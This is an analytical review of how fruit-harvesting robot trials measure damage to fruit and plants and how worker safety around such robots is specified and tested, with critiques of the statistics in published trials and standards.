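In the second test, Zhu and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping Nicoter apples, picked in Washington State on 9 October 2025, in cold storage for a month before inspecting them. They tested the robot at 60 and 95 percent of its maximum speed setting and included hand-picked apples that never touched the machine.

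| Condition | Apples | Bruised | Punctured | Rubbed by branches | Stemless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand only | 173 | 1.3% | 6.5% | 0% | not reported |
| Platform | 188 | 1.1% | 10.4% | 1.1% | not reported |
| Robot, 60% speed | 188 | 4.9% | 19.1% | 1.3% | 34.0% |
| Robot, 95% speed | 198 | 2.4% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 33.9% |

Each condition had three replicates, each a separate batch of fruit. The percentages seem to be averages across those batches, because many don't correspond to a whole number of apples. For example, 11.8 percent of 198 apples is 23.4.

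Comparing three ways of harvesting lets the team separate two sources of damage. The difference between hand-only and platform apples is the effect of the handling system (the conveyors and the bin filler), and the difference between platform and robot apples is the effect of robotic picking. The handling system raised the puncture rate by about 4 percentage points, and robotic picking raised it by a further 1.4 points at the higher speed and 8.7 at the lower. The handling system caused no apparent increase in bruising, while robotic picking raised the bruise rate by between 1.3 and 3.8 points.

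This is a good design, because comparing robot-picked apples with hand-only apples would have counted damage from the conveyors as damage from the arm. The subtraction assumes that the two steps act independently. They may not, because an apple that has lost its stem can't puncture its neighbours on the conveyor. The robot-picked apples might have had even more punctures if they had kept their stems.

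Zhu and colleagues take the 6.5 percent puncture rate in hand-picked apples as a sign that some of this damage was already there in the field. That is probably true, but fingernails and neighbouring stems can also pierce an apple during careful hand picking. Only an inspection on the tree would show which punctures were there before picking.

When the team lowered the speed to compare the damage, the slower robot had twice the bruise rate of the faster one and clearly more punctures. This is surprising because one would expect a slower arm to be gentler. The slow arm may press the apple against twigs for longer, but it is at least as likely that the batches differed for reasons unrelated to speed, such as which trees the apples came from or how they were stacked.

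Three replicates per speed are too few to settle this. Six batches can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if all three slow batches had come out worse than all three fast ones, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, and a clean split in either direction one time in 10. Zhu and colleagues don't report the rates for individual batches, so it is unclear whether the split was even that clean. The number of apples doesn't make up for the small number of batches, because apples from one batch share a tree, a handler and a crate.

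The bruise rates are also based on very few bruised apples: roughly nine for the robot at its slow speed, five at its fast speed and two in each of the other conditions. The robot probably bruises somewhat more fruit than people do, since it did so at both speeds, but the counts are too small to estimate how much more.

### A third of the apples had no stem

In the storage test, 34 percent of the apples were stemless at both speeds. A likely cause is the fixed half-turn that the cup makes to detach each apple, because the arm makes that turn however fast it travels.

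This figure has no hand-picked baseline. Zhu and colleagues define a stemless apple as one whose stem came off during picking and mark the category "not applicable" for the hand-picked conditions. But people pull out stems too, which is why guides for pickers warn against it. Counting the stemless apples among the 361 hand-picked ones would have taken a few minutes and shown how much of the 34 percent was due to the robot.

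The abstract says that 91.2 percent of the robot-picked fruit kept the highest grade, "with bruise rates between 2.4% and 4.9%". This reads as if both results described the same apples, but the grades come from EverCrisp and Pink Lady in Michigan and the bruise rates from Nicoter in Washington. The abstract also leaves out the stemless apples and the puncture rates of 12 to 19 percent. The paper's conclusion does the same. The team did publish the full table, which most teams don't do, though their discussion of it covers bruises and punctures, not the stems.

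Later papers can carry omissions like this forward. *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods* repeats the same grade and bruise figures in its summary of recent trials of a dual-arm apple robot. The review also calls the 80 percent success rate a "first-attempt" rate, although Zhu and colleagues counted every attempt, including retries.

In the United States, a missing stem apparently does not by itself lower an apple's grade. The federal standards neither require a stem nor list a missing one as a defect. The inspectors' instructions have headings for stem punctures, stem cracks and mouldy stems, but none for missing stems. An inspector could still mark an apple down if the stem tore the skin as it came out, or under a general clause about defects that harm the apple's appearance or its eating or shipping quality. Otherwise, a stemless apple can be graded Extra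 Fancy. The 2004 European rule for Class I also accepted a missing stalk if the break was clean.

The US grade is therefore a poor measure of whether a robot picks apples properly. A machine could pull the stem out of every apple and still get an excellent result. The grower needs to know whether the wounds lead to rot, but the storage test doesn't measure this, because its published categories do not include decay. Researchers could find out whether the 34 percent is a serious loss or mostly a cosmetic one by storing stemless and stemmed apples from the same trees for several months and counting the rotten ones in each group.

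The punctures are a more immediate problem. If an inspector treated them as unhealed breaks in the skin, all four groups, including the apples picked by hand, would exceed the 5 percent limit for serious damage. If they were all single stem punctures on apples sold in bags, the hand-only group would be within the 10 percent allowance, the platform group would be just over it, and the robot would fail at both speeds. Zhu and colleagues do not say what made the holes, so either reading is possible. They conclude that the main effect of the robot is "a modest shift from Extra Fancy to Fancy". This fits the immediate grades but is hard to reconcile with the punctures, because the Fancy grade does not allow broken skin either.

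### Softer blueberries

Blueberries are too small to inspect one by one for stems and scratches, so researchers often measure their firmness. *CLASP*, which describes a cluster-picking robot, uses a machine that reports firmness in grams of force per millimetre of compression.

| How the berries were picked | Average firmness | Compared with hand picking |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 196 g/mm | |
| Robot, autonomous grasping only | 166 g/mm | 15% lower |
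| Robot, fully autonomous | 154 g/mm | 21% lower |

The developers point out that the comparison is flawed because they measured the hand-picked berries immediately and the robot-picked ones about five hours later. Berries soften as they sit, particularly in warm weather, so some of the gap comes from the wait. Leaving the hand-picked berries on the same table for five hours would have avoided this, and the developers plan a test with matched times.

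They argue that the measured gap is an upper bound on the harm done by the robot, because the delay can only have made its berries look worse. That is true of the delay, but the actual harm could be greater than measured for two other reasons. First, the robot's gripper picked more unripe fruit. In a separate test, 90 percent of its berries were mature, compared with 98 percent for a human picker. Unripe blueberries are usually firmer, so they may have raised the robot's average firmness. Second, the drop experiments on blueberries suggest that a berry can keep softening for days after a knock, so a measurement after five hours could miss most of the softening.

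The developers also say that their result "compares favorably" with ordinary harvesting machines, which severely bruise 16 to 26 percent of blueberries. The two results can't be compared, because the developers measured a fall in average firmness and the figure for the machines is a share of berries. A 21 percent fall could mean that every berry became a little softer or that about a fifth of them turned to mush, and a buyer would react very differently to the two. To compare the robot with those machines, the developers would have to cut berries open and count the severely bruised ones. The standard to beat would be hand picking, which severely bruises 1 to 4 percent of berries.

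The robot may well be gentler on berries than a machine that shakes the whole bush, but the firmness test can't establish that.

### Five days on a shelf

Patel and colleagues tested their soft gripper, which closes around a fruit like a drawstring bag, on 56 tomatoes. A person held the gripper to each tomato and pulled, while motors opened and closed it. Right after picking, none of the tomatoes had visible damage. Five days later, two of the 23 medium tomatoes and three of the 33 small ones had bruises.

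The damage rate rose from zero to about 9 percent with no further picking. The bruises were only 2 to 4 mm long, and none led to mould or decay. But a team that stopped inspecting the fruit after the first day could truthfully have reported no damage.

Patel and colleagues also tried to show in advance that the gripper was gentle enough. They pressed other tomatoes until they burst or bruised visibly, averaged the forces needed, and found that the gripper's force stayed well below that average. If the gripper caused the five late bruises, staying below the average was not enough to prevent damage. The test measured only damage that appeared at once, so a force below the average can still cause a bruise that appears on day five. The average also doesn't show how much force the weakest tomatoes can take, and those are the most likely to be damaged.

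It is unclear whether the gripper caused the bruises, because tomatoes can get small dents from lying on a shelf and nobody stored a hand-picked group for the same five days for comparison. With only 56 fruit, the long-run bruise rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 19 percent. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that bruise rates have no standard benchmark, but they compare their result with typical damage rates of 20 to 29 percent for tomato-harvesting machines. A person held the gripper up to each tomato, so the comparison can't show how much damage a complete robot would do.

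Some developers claim that a robot can extend the shelf life of strawberries. *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) presents a tool that burns through the stem instead of cutting it, which is supposed to seal in water. The mechanism makes sense, and the claim is easy to test by weighing burnt-stem and cut-stem berries every day until they spoil.

A company's claim is harder to assess. In The Packer's *Harvest CROO touts commercially viable automated strawberry harvesting*, the robot maker Harvest CROO lists longer shelf life among its machine's advantages. The article also mentions removing pathogens, so any gain might come from treatment after picking rather than from gentler picking. A grower deciding whether to buy the machine would want to know how many days the berries lasted, at what temperature, and how long hand-picked berries from the same field lasted in the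 same storage.

### How often developers report damage

For a long time, most developers published no damage rate. The share of reviewed robots with a published damage rate rose from 20 percent in 2014 to 28 percent (13 of 47) in 2022. Eight of those 13 robots had reported rates of at least 10 percent, and the other five had rates of 5 percent or less.

Most of those figures covered only skin and flesh. Apples picked by one 2008 robot had no reported skin damage, but about 30 percent had lost their stems. That is close to the Michigan State figure from 17 years later, although the two robots and their apples may otherwise be very different.

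Of the five robots with a damage rate of 5 percent or less, only one had published field data to support it, from 240 fruit. A 5 percent rate in that sample is 12 damaged fruit, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 9 percent. For the other four, readers can't tell how many fruit the developers inspected or how long after picking they inspected them.

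## What harm is done to the plant and to other fruit?

A robot can put an undamaged apple in the bin but tear off the shoot it grew on, or knock two others to the ground while reaching for it. This harm is a side effect in the strict sense, because the pick still counts as a success. Inspecting the picked fruit, even after a month in storage, can't reveal it, so someone has to look at the plant or the ground, and few teams have. Of the 47 robots in the 2022 review, one had a published figure for spur damage and one for fruit knocked off the plant.

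### Apples that take their spur with them

When a robot pulls or twists an apple, the force travels through the stem into the spur. If the joint between stem and spur is still firm, the spur may break first and come away with the fruit. The grower won't see the loss until next spring at the earliest, when the tree has fewer blossoms.

The review gives a spur damage figure for only one robot, which Silwal, Davidson and colleagues (2017) present in *Design, integration, and field evaluation of a robotic apple harvester*. The robot picked 127 of the 150 apples it attempted, which they report as an 84 percent success rate. According to the review, 6.3 percent of the harvested apples had skin damage and 26 percent had spur damage. These percentages match 8 and 33 of the 127 picked apples, so spur damage was about four times as common as skin damage. If a pick with a damaged spur counted as a failure,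 the success rate would fall from 84 to 63 percent.

That robot is about a decade old, so its 26 percent figure is a poor guide to current machines. Like the Michigan State figure for stemless apples, it also needs to be compared with the rate for hand picking.

Losing a spur does not always mean losing an apple, either. SARE's *Development of a Machine Vision-Based Robotic Apple Crop Load Management System*, a progress report on a Pennsylvania State University project, describes artificial spur extinction, in which growers remove spurs on purpose so that the tree carries fewer flower buds. The project aims to have a robot help with this. But unlike a grower thinning spurs, a harvesting robot does not choose which ones it breaks. The damage therefore matters most on trees with few buds to spare.

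### Cut stems in a pepper greenhouse

A sweet-pepper plant bears several batches of fruit in a season. If a robot cuts the main stem, the grower loses most or all of the later peppers on that stem, and the loss builds up over the following weeks.

*Improving obstacle awareness for robotic harvesting of sweet-pepper* (Bac, 2015) reports one of the few trials with a written definition of plant damage. The team tested its robot in a commercial Dutch greenhouse in June 2014. A stem counted as damaged if the robot cut more than 0.5 cm into it or pulled it apart, and a leaf if the robot cut more than 2 cm into it or detached it.

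The team tested two grippers. The Fin Ray held the pepper with flexible fingers and cut the peduncle with scissors. The Lip-type held the pepper with a suction cup and closed two lips around it to make the cut. The team tested each gripper in the unmodified crop and in a simplified crop with leaves and clustered fruit removed. Bac reports the damage as percentages, from which the numbers of damaged stems can be calculated.

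| Gripper and crop | Stems labelled | Stems damaged | Peppers harvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin Ray, unmodified | 46 | 2 (4%) | 3 |
| Fin Ray, simplified | 69 | 9 (13%) | 12 |
| Lip-type, unmodified | 78 | 0 | 1 |
| Lip-type, simplified | 69 | 0 | 13 |

The robot damaged nine stems, or 13 percent, to harvest twelve peppers. The percentage seems bad but perhaps fixable, but the damage is much worse relative to the harvest. A grower would want to know the damage per pepper harvested, while the rate per stem depends on how many plants the team labelled and how often the robot tried to pick from each one.

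Surprisingly, simplifying the crop seemed to raise stem damage, from 4 to 13 percent. The difference could be due to chance, since it is based on eleven stems in all. Or the gripper may have reached further in once the leaves were gone. Bac notes that the Fin Ray cut into the stem when it went too deep.

Leaf damage, by contrast, was lower in the simplified crop. The Fin Ray damaged about 35 leaves per 100 stems in the unmodified crop and none in the simplified crop, where people had already removed the leaves. A damage rate of zero in a simplified crop may therefore only mean that the parts at risk were removed beforehand.

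The Lip-type never damaged a stem, but this was partly luck, because when a lip hit the stem, the pepper slipped off the suction cup and the cut failed. Bac found the suction and the cutting force too weak and recommends more suction in future work. A stronger version might harvest more peppers but also cut stems, so it would need a new damage test. In one case, the weak version's knife failed to get through the target's peduncle but cut into a neighbouring pepper.

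This robot was also required not to spread diseases. A blade that cuts one plant after another could carry infected sap between them. But none of the 13 performance indicators in the thesis covers disease, so the trial could not show whether the robot met this requirement.

### Does it help to know where the stem is?

Bac's main idea was that a robot would do less harm if it knew where the stem was. Greenhouse peppers grow along support wires, which the robot used to find the stems. It then calculated which side of the stem the pepper hung on and approached from that side, so that the stem would be behind the pepper and not between the blades. Without this information, the robot approached from straight ahead or from 15 degrees to either side.

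The team had the robot approach each fruit twice from the same position, less than three minutes apart, first without stem information and then with it. With the Fin Ray, the share of damaged stems fell from 7 percent (three stems) to 4 percent (two) in the unmodified crop, and from 19 percent (thirteen) to 13 percent (nine) in the simplified one.

The team measured damage somewhat differently for the two approaches. They had switched off cutting for the first, so an observer recorded damage whenever a stem lay between the blades. Some of those stems might have received only a nick of less than 0.5 cm, which would not have counted as damage in the second approach. The improvement may therefore look larger than it was.

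Four stems are also too few to settle the question. Suppose that stem information makes no difference. Each stem that fared differently in the two approaches is then equally likely to have done better in either. In the most favourable case, only four stems differed and all four did better with the information. The probability that all four would agree, in one direction or the other, is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

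The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1 in 20, so a difference of four stems could not have reached it.

Bac reports that the effect was not significant and therefore rejects the hypothesis, but the trial was too small to reject or confirm it. The project's final report, *Sweet-Pepper Harvesting Robot* (Hemming, Bontsema and colleagues, 2014), states that stem damage decreased and does not mention significance. The abstract of the journal version, *Performance Evaluation of a Harvesting Robot for Sweet Pepper* (2017), does the same. The idea is still a good one, but the abstract makes it seem much better supported than it is.

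### Kiwifruit on the ground

Fallen fruit is the easiest harm to see. In New Zealand, kiwifruit hang in clusters from an overhead canopy, and *Robotic kiwifruit harvesting using machine vision, convolutional neural networks, and robotic arms* (Williams, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-armed robot that picks them from below. The trial is a good model for counting losses. The researchers taped off test areas in three orchards and counted the fruit by hand several times. After the robot passed, they counted the kiwifruit in the machine, on the ground and still on the vine.

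The robot harvested 51.0 percent of 1,456 kiwifruit, lost 24.6 percent and left 24.5 percent, so it lost about one fruit for every two it harvested. The team used video to distinguish fruit that the robot picked and then dropped from fruit that it knocked off without trying to pick. It dropped about twice as many as it knocked off. Williams and colleagues report that it dropped 15.7 percent of the crop and knocked off 7.7 percent, while the 2022 review gives 15.3 and 6.7 percent.

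The abstract closes with the 51.0 percent and a cycle time of 5.5 seconds, but neither figure shows that a quarter of the crop ended up on the ground. In *Improvements to and large‐scale evaluation of a robotic kiwifruit harvester* (2019), Penhall, Lim and the rest of the team give the loss rate as 23.4 percent and name this and the machine's speed as the two reasons it was not commercially viable.

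*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019), a thesis from the same project that appeared online in 2025, gives figures for the 2018 season.

| Share of all kiwifruit | Williams and colleagues | Bell, 2018 season |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested | 51.0% | 56% |
| Lost | 24.6% | 9% |
| Left on the vine | 24.5% | 35% |
| Lost per 100 harvested | 48 | 16 |

The harvest success rate rose by only 5 percentage points, while the losses per harvested fruit fell by two thirds. The drop in losses probably matters more to a grower, because a person can still pick a kiwifruit that the robot left on the vine. Judged by harvest success rate alone, the robot would seem to have barely improved. The comparison is rough, though, because the orchards may have differed.

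Bell also explains how the fruit fell. Sometimes the robot's hand hit the target or its neighbour while rising or turning. Sometimes the hand closed before the kiwifruit was fully inside, then flung it away or missed the chute. Sometimes the robot pulled so hard that the canopy shook and other fruit dropped. Collisions were more likely because the vision system took only one pair of pictures before the robot picked several fruit. Kiwifruit in a cluster lean on one another, so removing one moves the rest, and the whole canopy rises as it gets lighter. As a result, the robot was soon reaching for places where the fruit no longer was.

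Bell tried six ways of detaching kiwifruit by hand, 30 times each, to find a gentler method. A straight pull took the most force and shook other kiwifruit to the ground. Holding the fruit still and pushing its stem sideways detached it cleanly with little force. Cutting the stem spared the plant but left a stub on the fruit, and stubs can puncture other kiwifruit in the bin.

### What the newest apple trials leave out

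The pepper and kiwifruit trials took place in 2018 or earlier. Newer robots may well be gentler, but recent papers give little evidence either way.

The Michigan State robot designed by Zhu and colleagues detaches apples with a half-turn, partly because a harder pull would shake neighbouring apples and could make them fall. The team also ran the arms slightly below full speed to limit disturbance to the canopy. They acknowledge that the arms "inevitably interact with surrounding foliage and branches", and that a branch sometimes knocks an apple off the suction cup on the way out.

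But their results do not include a count of broken spurs, broken branches or apples on the ground. About 348 of the robot's 1,738 attempts failed, and the paper does not report how many of those apples stayed on the tree and how many fell. This matters because the grower can send someone to pick the apples that stayed. The 348 do not include any neighbouring apples that the arms knocked down, because the robot was not trying to pick them.

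Such counts are feasible. Brawner and colleagues counted broken branches for their over-the-row cider apple harvester in 2025, and Munn's orchard simulation automatically records snapped branches and dropped fruit. A developer of a selective robot could do the same on real trees, where the claim that the robot is gentler than a shaking machine most needs support.

### Why so few teams count

One reason is timing. The last pepper test took place on 30 June 2014 and the research project ended on 30 September, so the team had three months to find out how many peppers the damaged stems failed to produce, while also finishing its other work. Damage to apple spurs takes longer to assess. The Washington trees that the Michigan State robot picked in October 2025 would have flowered again in spring 2026, shortly before Zhu and colleagues published their paper. They would have learned little from a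 visit then unless someone had recorded the spurs before the harvest.

It is also unclear who should measure this damage. The packer inspects the fruit against a written grade and has a financial reason to do so, but never sees the branch the apple came from. The grower, who owns the tree, sees the branch months later, when frost, pruning or a heavy crop could equally explain a bare patch. A developer who measures the damage will probably publish a number that makes its robot look worse than those of competitors who never checked.

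### What better counts and gentler robots would cost

Counting fallen fruit is the cheapest place to start. If people also count the crop before the robot arrives, they can check their work:

fruit before = fruit in the container + fruit on the ground + fruit left on the plant

The ground needs clearing before the trial because fruit also falls by itself. Counting the whole crop by hand can take longer than the trial. The kiwifruit robot worked for 68 minutes, and counting 1,456 kiwifruit three times, at an assumed one second each, would take about 73 minutes. A team short of time could skip the first count and still learn how much fruit fell, but it would have no first count to check the later ones against. With or without the first count, the team would miss fruit that the robot bruised and left hanging.

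The quick way to check for spur damage is to look for a piece of spur on each picked apple, which adds a few seconds to an inspection that many teams already do. This misses spurs that broke but stayed in the tree. To find those, someone has to tag the spurs before the harvest and check them afterwards. Estimating a damage rate of around 26 percent to within 5 percentage points would take about 300 picked apples, or roughly 43 trees if the robot picks 7 from each. Assuming half a minute per spur for tagging and checking, that is two and a half hours of work, plus the same again for a hand-picked comparison. The sample actually needs to be somewhat larger, because spurs on the same tree tend to have similar outcomes.

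To help prevent the damage, Bell suggests a smaller or softer hand and a slower approach near the fruit. Slowing down adds time to every pick. For the Michigan State robot, one extra second would lengthen an arm's cycle by about 13 percent.

Zhu and colleagues propose limiting how hard the arm may press against leaves and flexible branches, and banning any contact with trunks, trellis wires and stakes. The robot would have to tell these apart, which is difficult. When Bac tried to sort pepper plants into hard and soft obstacles, the software recognised 92 percent of the soft ones but only 59 percent of the hard ones, which matter most. Current vision software would probably do much better, but a team would still have to test it in its own orchard.

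A limit on contact with branches would not protect the spurs, because the pull reaches a spur through the apple's stem. The robot would also need to limit how hard it pulls on the fruit and give up on apples that are too firmly attached, which would lower its success rate. Better sensing could help a little, because an arm that stops pulling the moment an apple comes off should shake the branch less. *Detecting apple abscission during robotic harvesting with force and pressure sensing* (Krueger, Gehrke and colleagues) describes work on recognising that moment, so that the arm can move straight on to storing the apple.

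The most direct test of spur damage is to count the blossoms the next spring. Counting costs little, but the team needs funding that lasts beyond the harvest and a grower who will prune the robot-picked and hand-picked trees the same way. The team also needs to know how much fruit each tree carried, because crop load can affect the next year's bloom. Hort Innovation's *AP19003 final report*, on Australian apple orchards, followed the variety 'Rosy Glow' for five seasons and found that trees flowered most consistently from year to year at a crop load of 8 fruit per square centimetre of trunk cross-section. If the robot picked the more heavily laden trees, a poor bloom the next spring could be due to the previous crop rather than the robot. A light crop could also hide real damage, so the fairest comparison is between robot-picked and hand-picked trees that carried about the same amount of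 fruit.

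## How is safety around workers specified and tested?

Worker safety needs its own specification because an injury, unlike broken spurs or fallen kiwifruit, shouldn't be weighed against the value of the harvest. Many of the existing rules come from factories, where robots usually have marked areas and level floors. In a row of fruit, people and machines may have to share the only path.

### Sharing a row

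The University of Lincoln and Saga Robotics have developed fleets of robots that monitor, pick and transport soft fruit on working farms, according to the University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)*. Pickers on these farms may meet a robot coming the other way or work a few steps from one that is picking. The Michigan State apple robot has a tractor driver and an operator with a button panel beside the machine. When a faulty joint triggers its emergency stop, someone has to move the arms back by hand, so a person is closest to the arms just after a fault. The arms then run an automatic sequence to find their starting positions.

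A moving platform can run someone over or trap them against a post. Small farm robots usually have top speeds of 4 to 8 km/h, from a walking pace to a jog, according to COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021), a test protocol from an EU-funded project.

An arm is lighter but moves with less warning. At the setting the Michigan State team used in the orchard, an arm's tip moves about 0.8 m in 1.5 seconds during a full sideways sweep. Its average speed is roughly 0.5 m/s, and its top speed is about twice that because the arm starts and ends at rest.

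Some robots also carry a blade. Dogtooth's strawberry picker, described in Ingenia's *Fruit-picking robots*, holds the stalk in slender grippers while a cutting edge extends forward and cuts above them. A blade can cut a finger at almost any speed, so slowing the arm reduces the danger much less than it would with a blunt tip.

### Why safety is a condition and not a score

If a developer gave a robot one point per apple and took off 1,000 points for hitting someone, the Michigan State robot, at the 410 apples an hour estimated earlier, would regain the points lost in a collision in about two and a half hours. A larger penalty would only lengthen that time. It also wouldn't help in a short trial, where a careful robot and a reckless one would probably both hit nobody. Neither would lose any points, so the reckless robot would score higher by picking faster.

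When safety is a condition for success, the robot has to meet it before its speed counts. In the COVR protocol, the tester sends the robot towards an obstacle ten times, and the robot fails if it makes one bad stop. The developer then has to slow the robot down or change its safety settings, and start the test again.

No condition can require zero risk, since every sensor and brake fails occasionally. Standards therefore set in advance how reliable a safety function must be. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, generally required "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition sets minimum levels for specific functions. The standard still accepts some risk, but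 a developer can't justify more risk by harvesting more apples.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

ISO 10218 describes several ways for people and robots to work together, two of which suit a moving arm. With *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person, but only gently. The 2025 edition lists pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body and recommends rounded edges and soft surfaces, which a blade can't have. With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows down or stops before it touches anyone.

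The second method depends on the *separation distance*, the gap between robot and person that must remain for the robot to stop in time. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. Hartmann and colleagues explain that ISO 10218-2:2025 absorbed this document and moved the formula into a binding annex. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, write it as

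S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In the table's invented example, a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.28 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels while reacting | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
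| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.25 m |
| C | How far a body part can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it | 0 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about where the person and the robot are | 0.20 m |
| S | Separation distance | 2.03 m |

The person's walking makes up 63 percent of the total. The 1.6 m/s speed is the standard value for walking in ISO 13855, a related standard on where to place safety sensors. The value for a reaching hand or arm is 2.0 m/s, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). ISO 13855 does not consider running, jumping or falling, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024). Someone running at 4 m/s would need a distance of almost 4 m.

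Setting C to zero gives a low estimate of the required distance. For a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when something breaks them, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives C, the extra distance, as 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain detects. At d = 30, that adds 128 mm.

A person and a robot close the gap between them at 2.6 m/s until the robot reacts, so every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required separation. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that designers have to use the worst-case reaction time, not the average. If the software normally reacts in 0.3 seconds but occasionally takes 0.8, the robot needs 3.33 m of separation.

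Halving the robot's speed, with the same brakes, reduces the required distance only from 2.03 to 1.29 m. Even at very low speed, the robot would need 0.68 m, because the person keeps walking during the reaction time. Keeping two metres apart is easy in a factory but hard between two rows of strawberries. A robot that has to pick within arm's reach of people would therefore need another form of protection, such as limits on force, at least at close range.

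### What the Michigan State safety filter does

To apply the formula, a robot has to measure how far away the nearest person is. The robot in Zhu and colleagues doesn't do this. Its "safety filter", which only keeps the joints within their permitted range, uses a *control barrier function*, a rule that limits a movement more tightly the closer it gets to a boundary:

speed towards the limit ≤ 5 × distance left to the limit

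For example, when the sliding joint that extends the arm is 10 cm from its end stop, the filter limits its speed towards the stop to 0.5 m/s. At 2 cm, the limit is 0.1 m/s. If the planned movement is slower than the limit, the filter does not change it.

This is a sensible way to stop the arm damaging itself. The paper's claim of "formal guarantees that joint motion remains within safe operating limits" is accurate, but the guarantees cover only joint motion.

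The same mathematics can protect people if the robot can sense them. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) replaces the distance to a joint limit with the distance to a person. Its filter predicts how close the robot would get to the person while braking.

Adding this to the apple robot would require sensors that monitor its surroundings continuously, not just new software. The detector accepts words as prompts, so a developer could prompt it with "person" as well as "apple". But the camera faces the tree, and the robot analyses a new picture only once an arm has moved out of view. With both arms working, that is probably every few seconds, during which a person can walk several metres. The supervised prototype can reasonably rely on its operator to keep people away, but an unsupervised version couldn't.

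### The UK tests

In 2025, the UK's Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) issued three tests, and a robot must pass each one before moving on to the next. The first uses recorded images, the second uses real people, and the third has the robot drive at obstacles.

ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), short for human–robot interaction, describes the offline test. The developer runs the robot's software on recorded image sequences in which people have already been labelled. The main results are

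precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all labelled people

Low precision means false alarms, and low recall means missed people. The test requires a pass but lets each project choose the pass mark, giving 0.9 for both measures as an example. ARRNet also lists the F1 score, which combines the two measures but weights missed people and false alarms equally, even though recall should count for more when judging safety.

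Even recall can miss a serious fault, because it doesn't show how the missed detections are spread across people. Suppose ten people each appear in 100 images. Recall is 0.9 if the software misses each person in ten images, and also if it finds nine people every time and never finds the tenth. In the first case, the robot might stop a fraction of a second late. In the second, it might not stop for the tenth person at all. Reporting the longest run of missed images for each person would distinguish the two cases. The images are also public, so a developer could tune its software to them.

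A companion document, also called ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), describes the live test, in which the robot stands still on a path 10 to 20 m long and 2 to 4 m wide that imitates a strawberry polytunnel. Adults in light, dark or high-visibility clothing stand in front of the robot or walk past it, some of them carrying trays or partly hidden. Other trials use dummies, trolleys and cardboard boxes. The robot signals each detection with a sound or light, and an observer records whether the detection was correct. The result is the share of trials with a successful detection, for each scenario and overall, again with no pass mark.

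In the third test, ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), the robot drives down the path at a typical speed of 0.5 to 1.0 m/s, with dummies and objects in place of people. In some trials the obstacle is already on the path, and in others it enters the path five seconds before the robot would arrive. The first part of the test measures how the robot stops, and the second measures how much room it leaves if it steers around the obstacle. Testers repeat each trial at least five times, and this test does have pass marks.

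| Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | At least 95% of trials |
| Reaction time, from detection to control action | At most 0.5 s |
| Gap after stopping, or when passing | At least 300 mm |
| Stopping position | Within 50 mm of the calculated point |
| Collisions | None |

Testers measure reaction time from the moment the robot detects the obstacle, so a robot that takes a second to detect a dummy could still pass the reaction-time requirement. The separation formula has to include this second. Testers also record the distance to the obstacle at detection, which would reveal the delay, but there is no pass mark for that distance.

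A robot could also pass with a reaction time longer than its separation distance allows for. If the robot in the invented case took the permitted 0.5 seconds to react, it would need 2.55 m of separation instead of 2.03 m.

The test scenarios are fairly easy. With five seconds' notice at 1.0 m/s, the obstacle appears 5 m ahead, whereas a picker stepping out from behind a plant may appear 1 m away. The moving dummies cross the robot's path at up to 1 m/s, and none walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The ground is firm and dry. The light is between 100 and 1,000 lux, whereas COVR's example of a May morning in a field is 10,000 lux. Strong light can matter a great deal, since overexposed images caused problems for the earlier Michigan State robot.

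All three tests concern only the vehicle, which is their biggest gap for a harvesting robot. They check whether a platform of up to 2 m² detects people and stops, but not whether an arm stops when someone reaches for the same strawberry.

### What a clean record proves

The strictness of a 95 percent minimum detection rate depends on the number of trials. With five trials, the robot has to succeed every time, because four out of five is 80 percent. With 100 trials, it can miss five times and still meet the requirement, even if all five misses involve the same half-hidden dummy. The ban on collisions would expose this problem if the dummy stood in the robot's way, but not if it stood just beside the path.

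Suppose instead that a robot never misses. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that misses one person in a hundred still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. So 300 trials without a miss rule out miss rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
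|---|---|
| 5 (ARRNet's minimum) | 45% |
| 10 (COVR's minimum) | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

On a farm where people and robots meet 100 times a day, a 1 percent miss rate means about one missed person a day. Most misses won't cause an injury, because people step aside and robots often have a bumper that stops them on contact. But one miss a day is still far more frequent than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a miss, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

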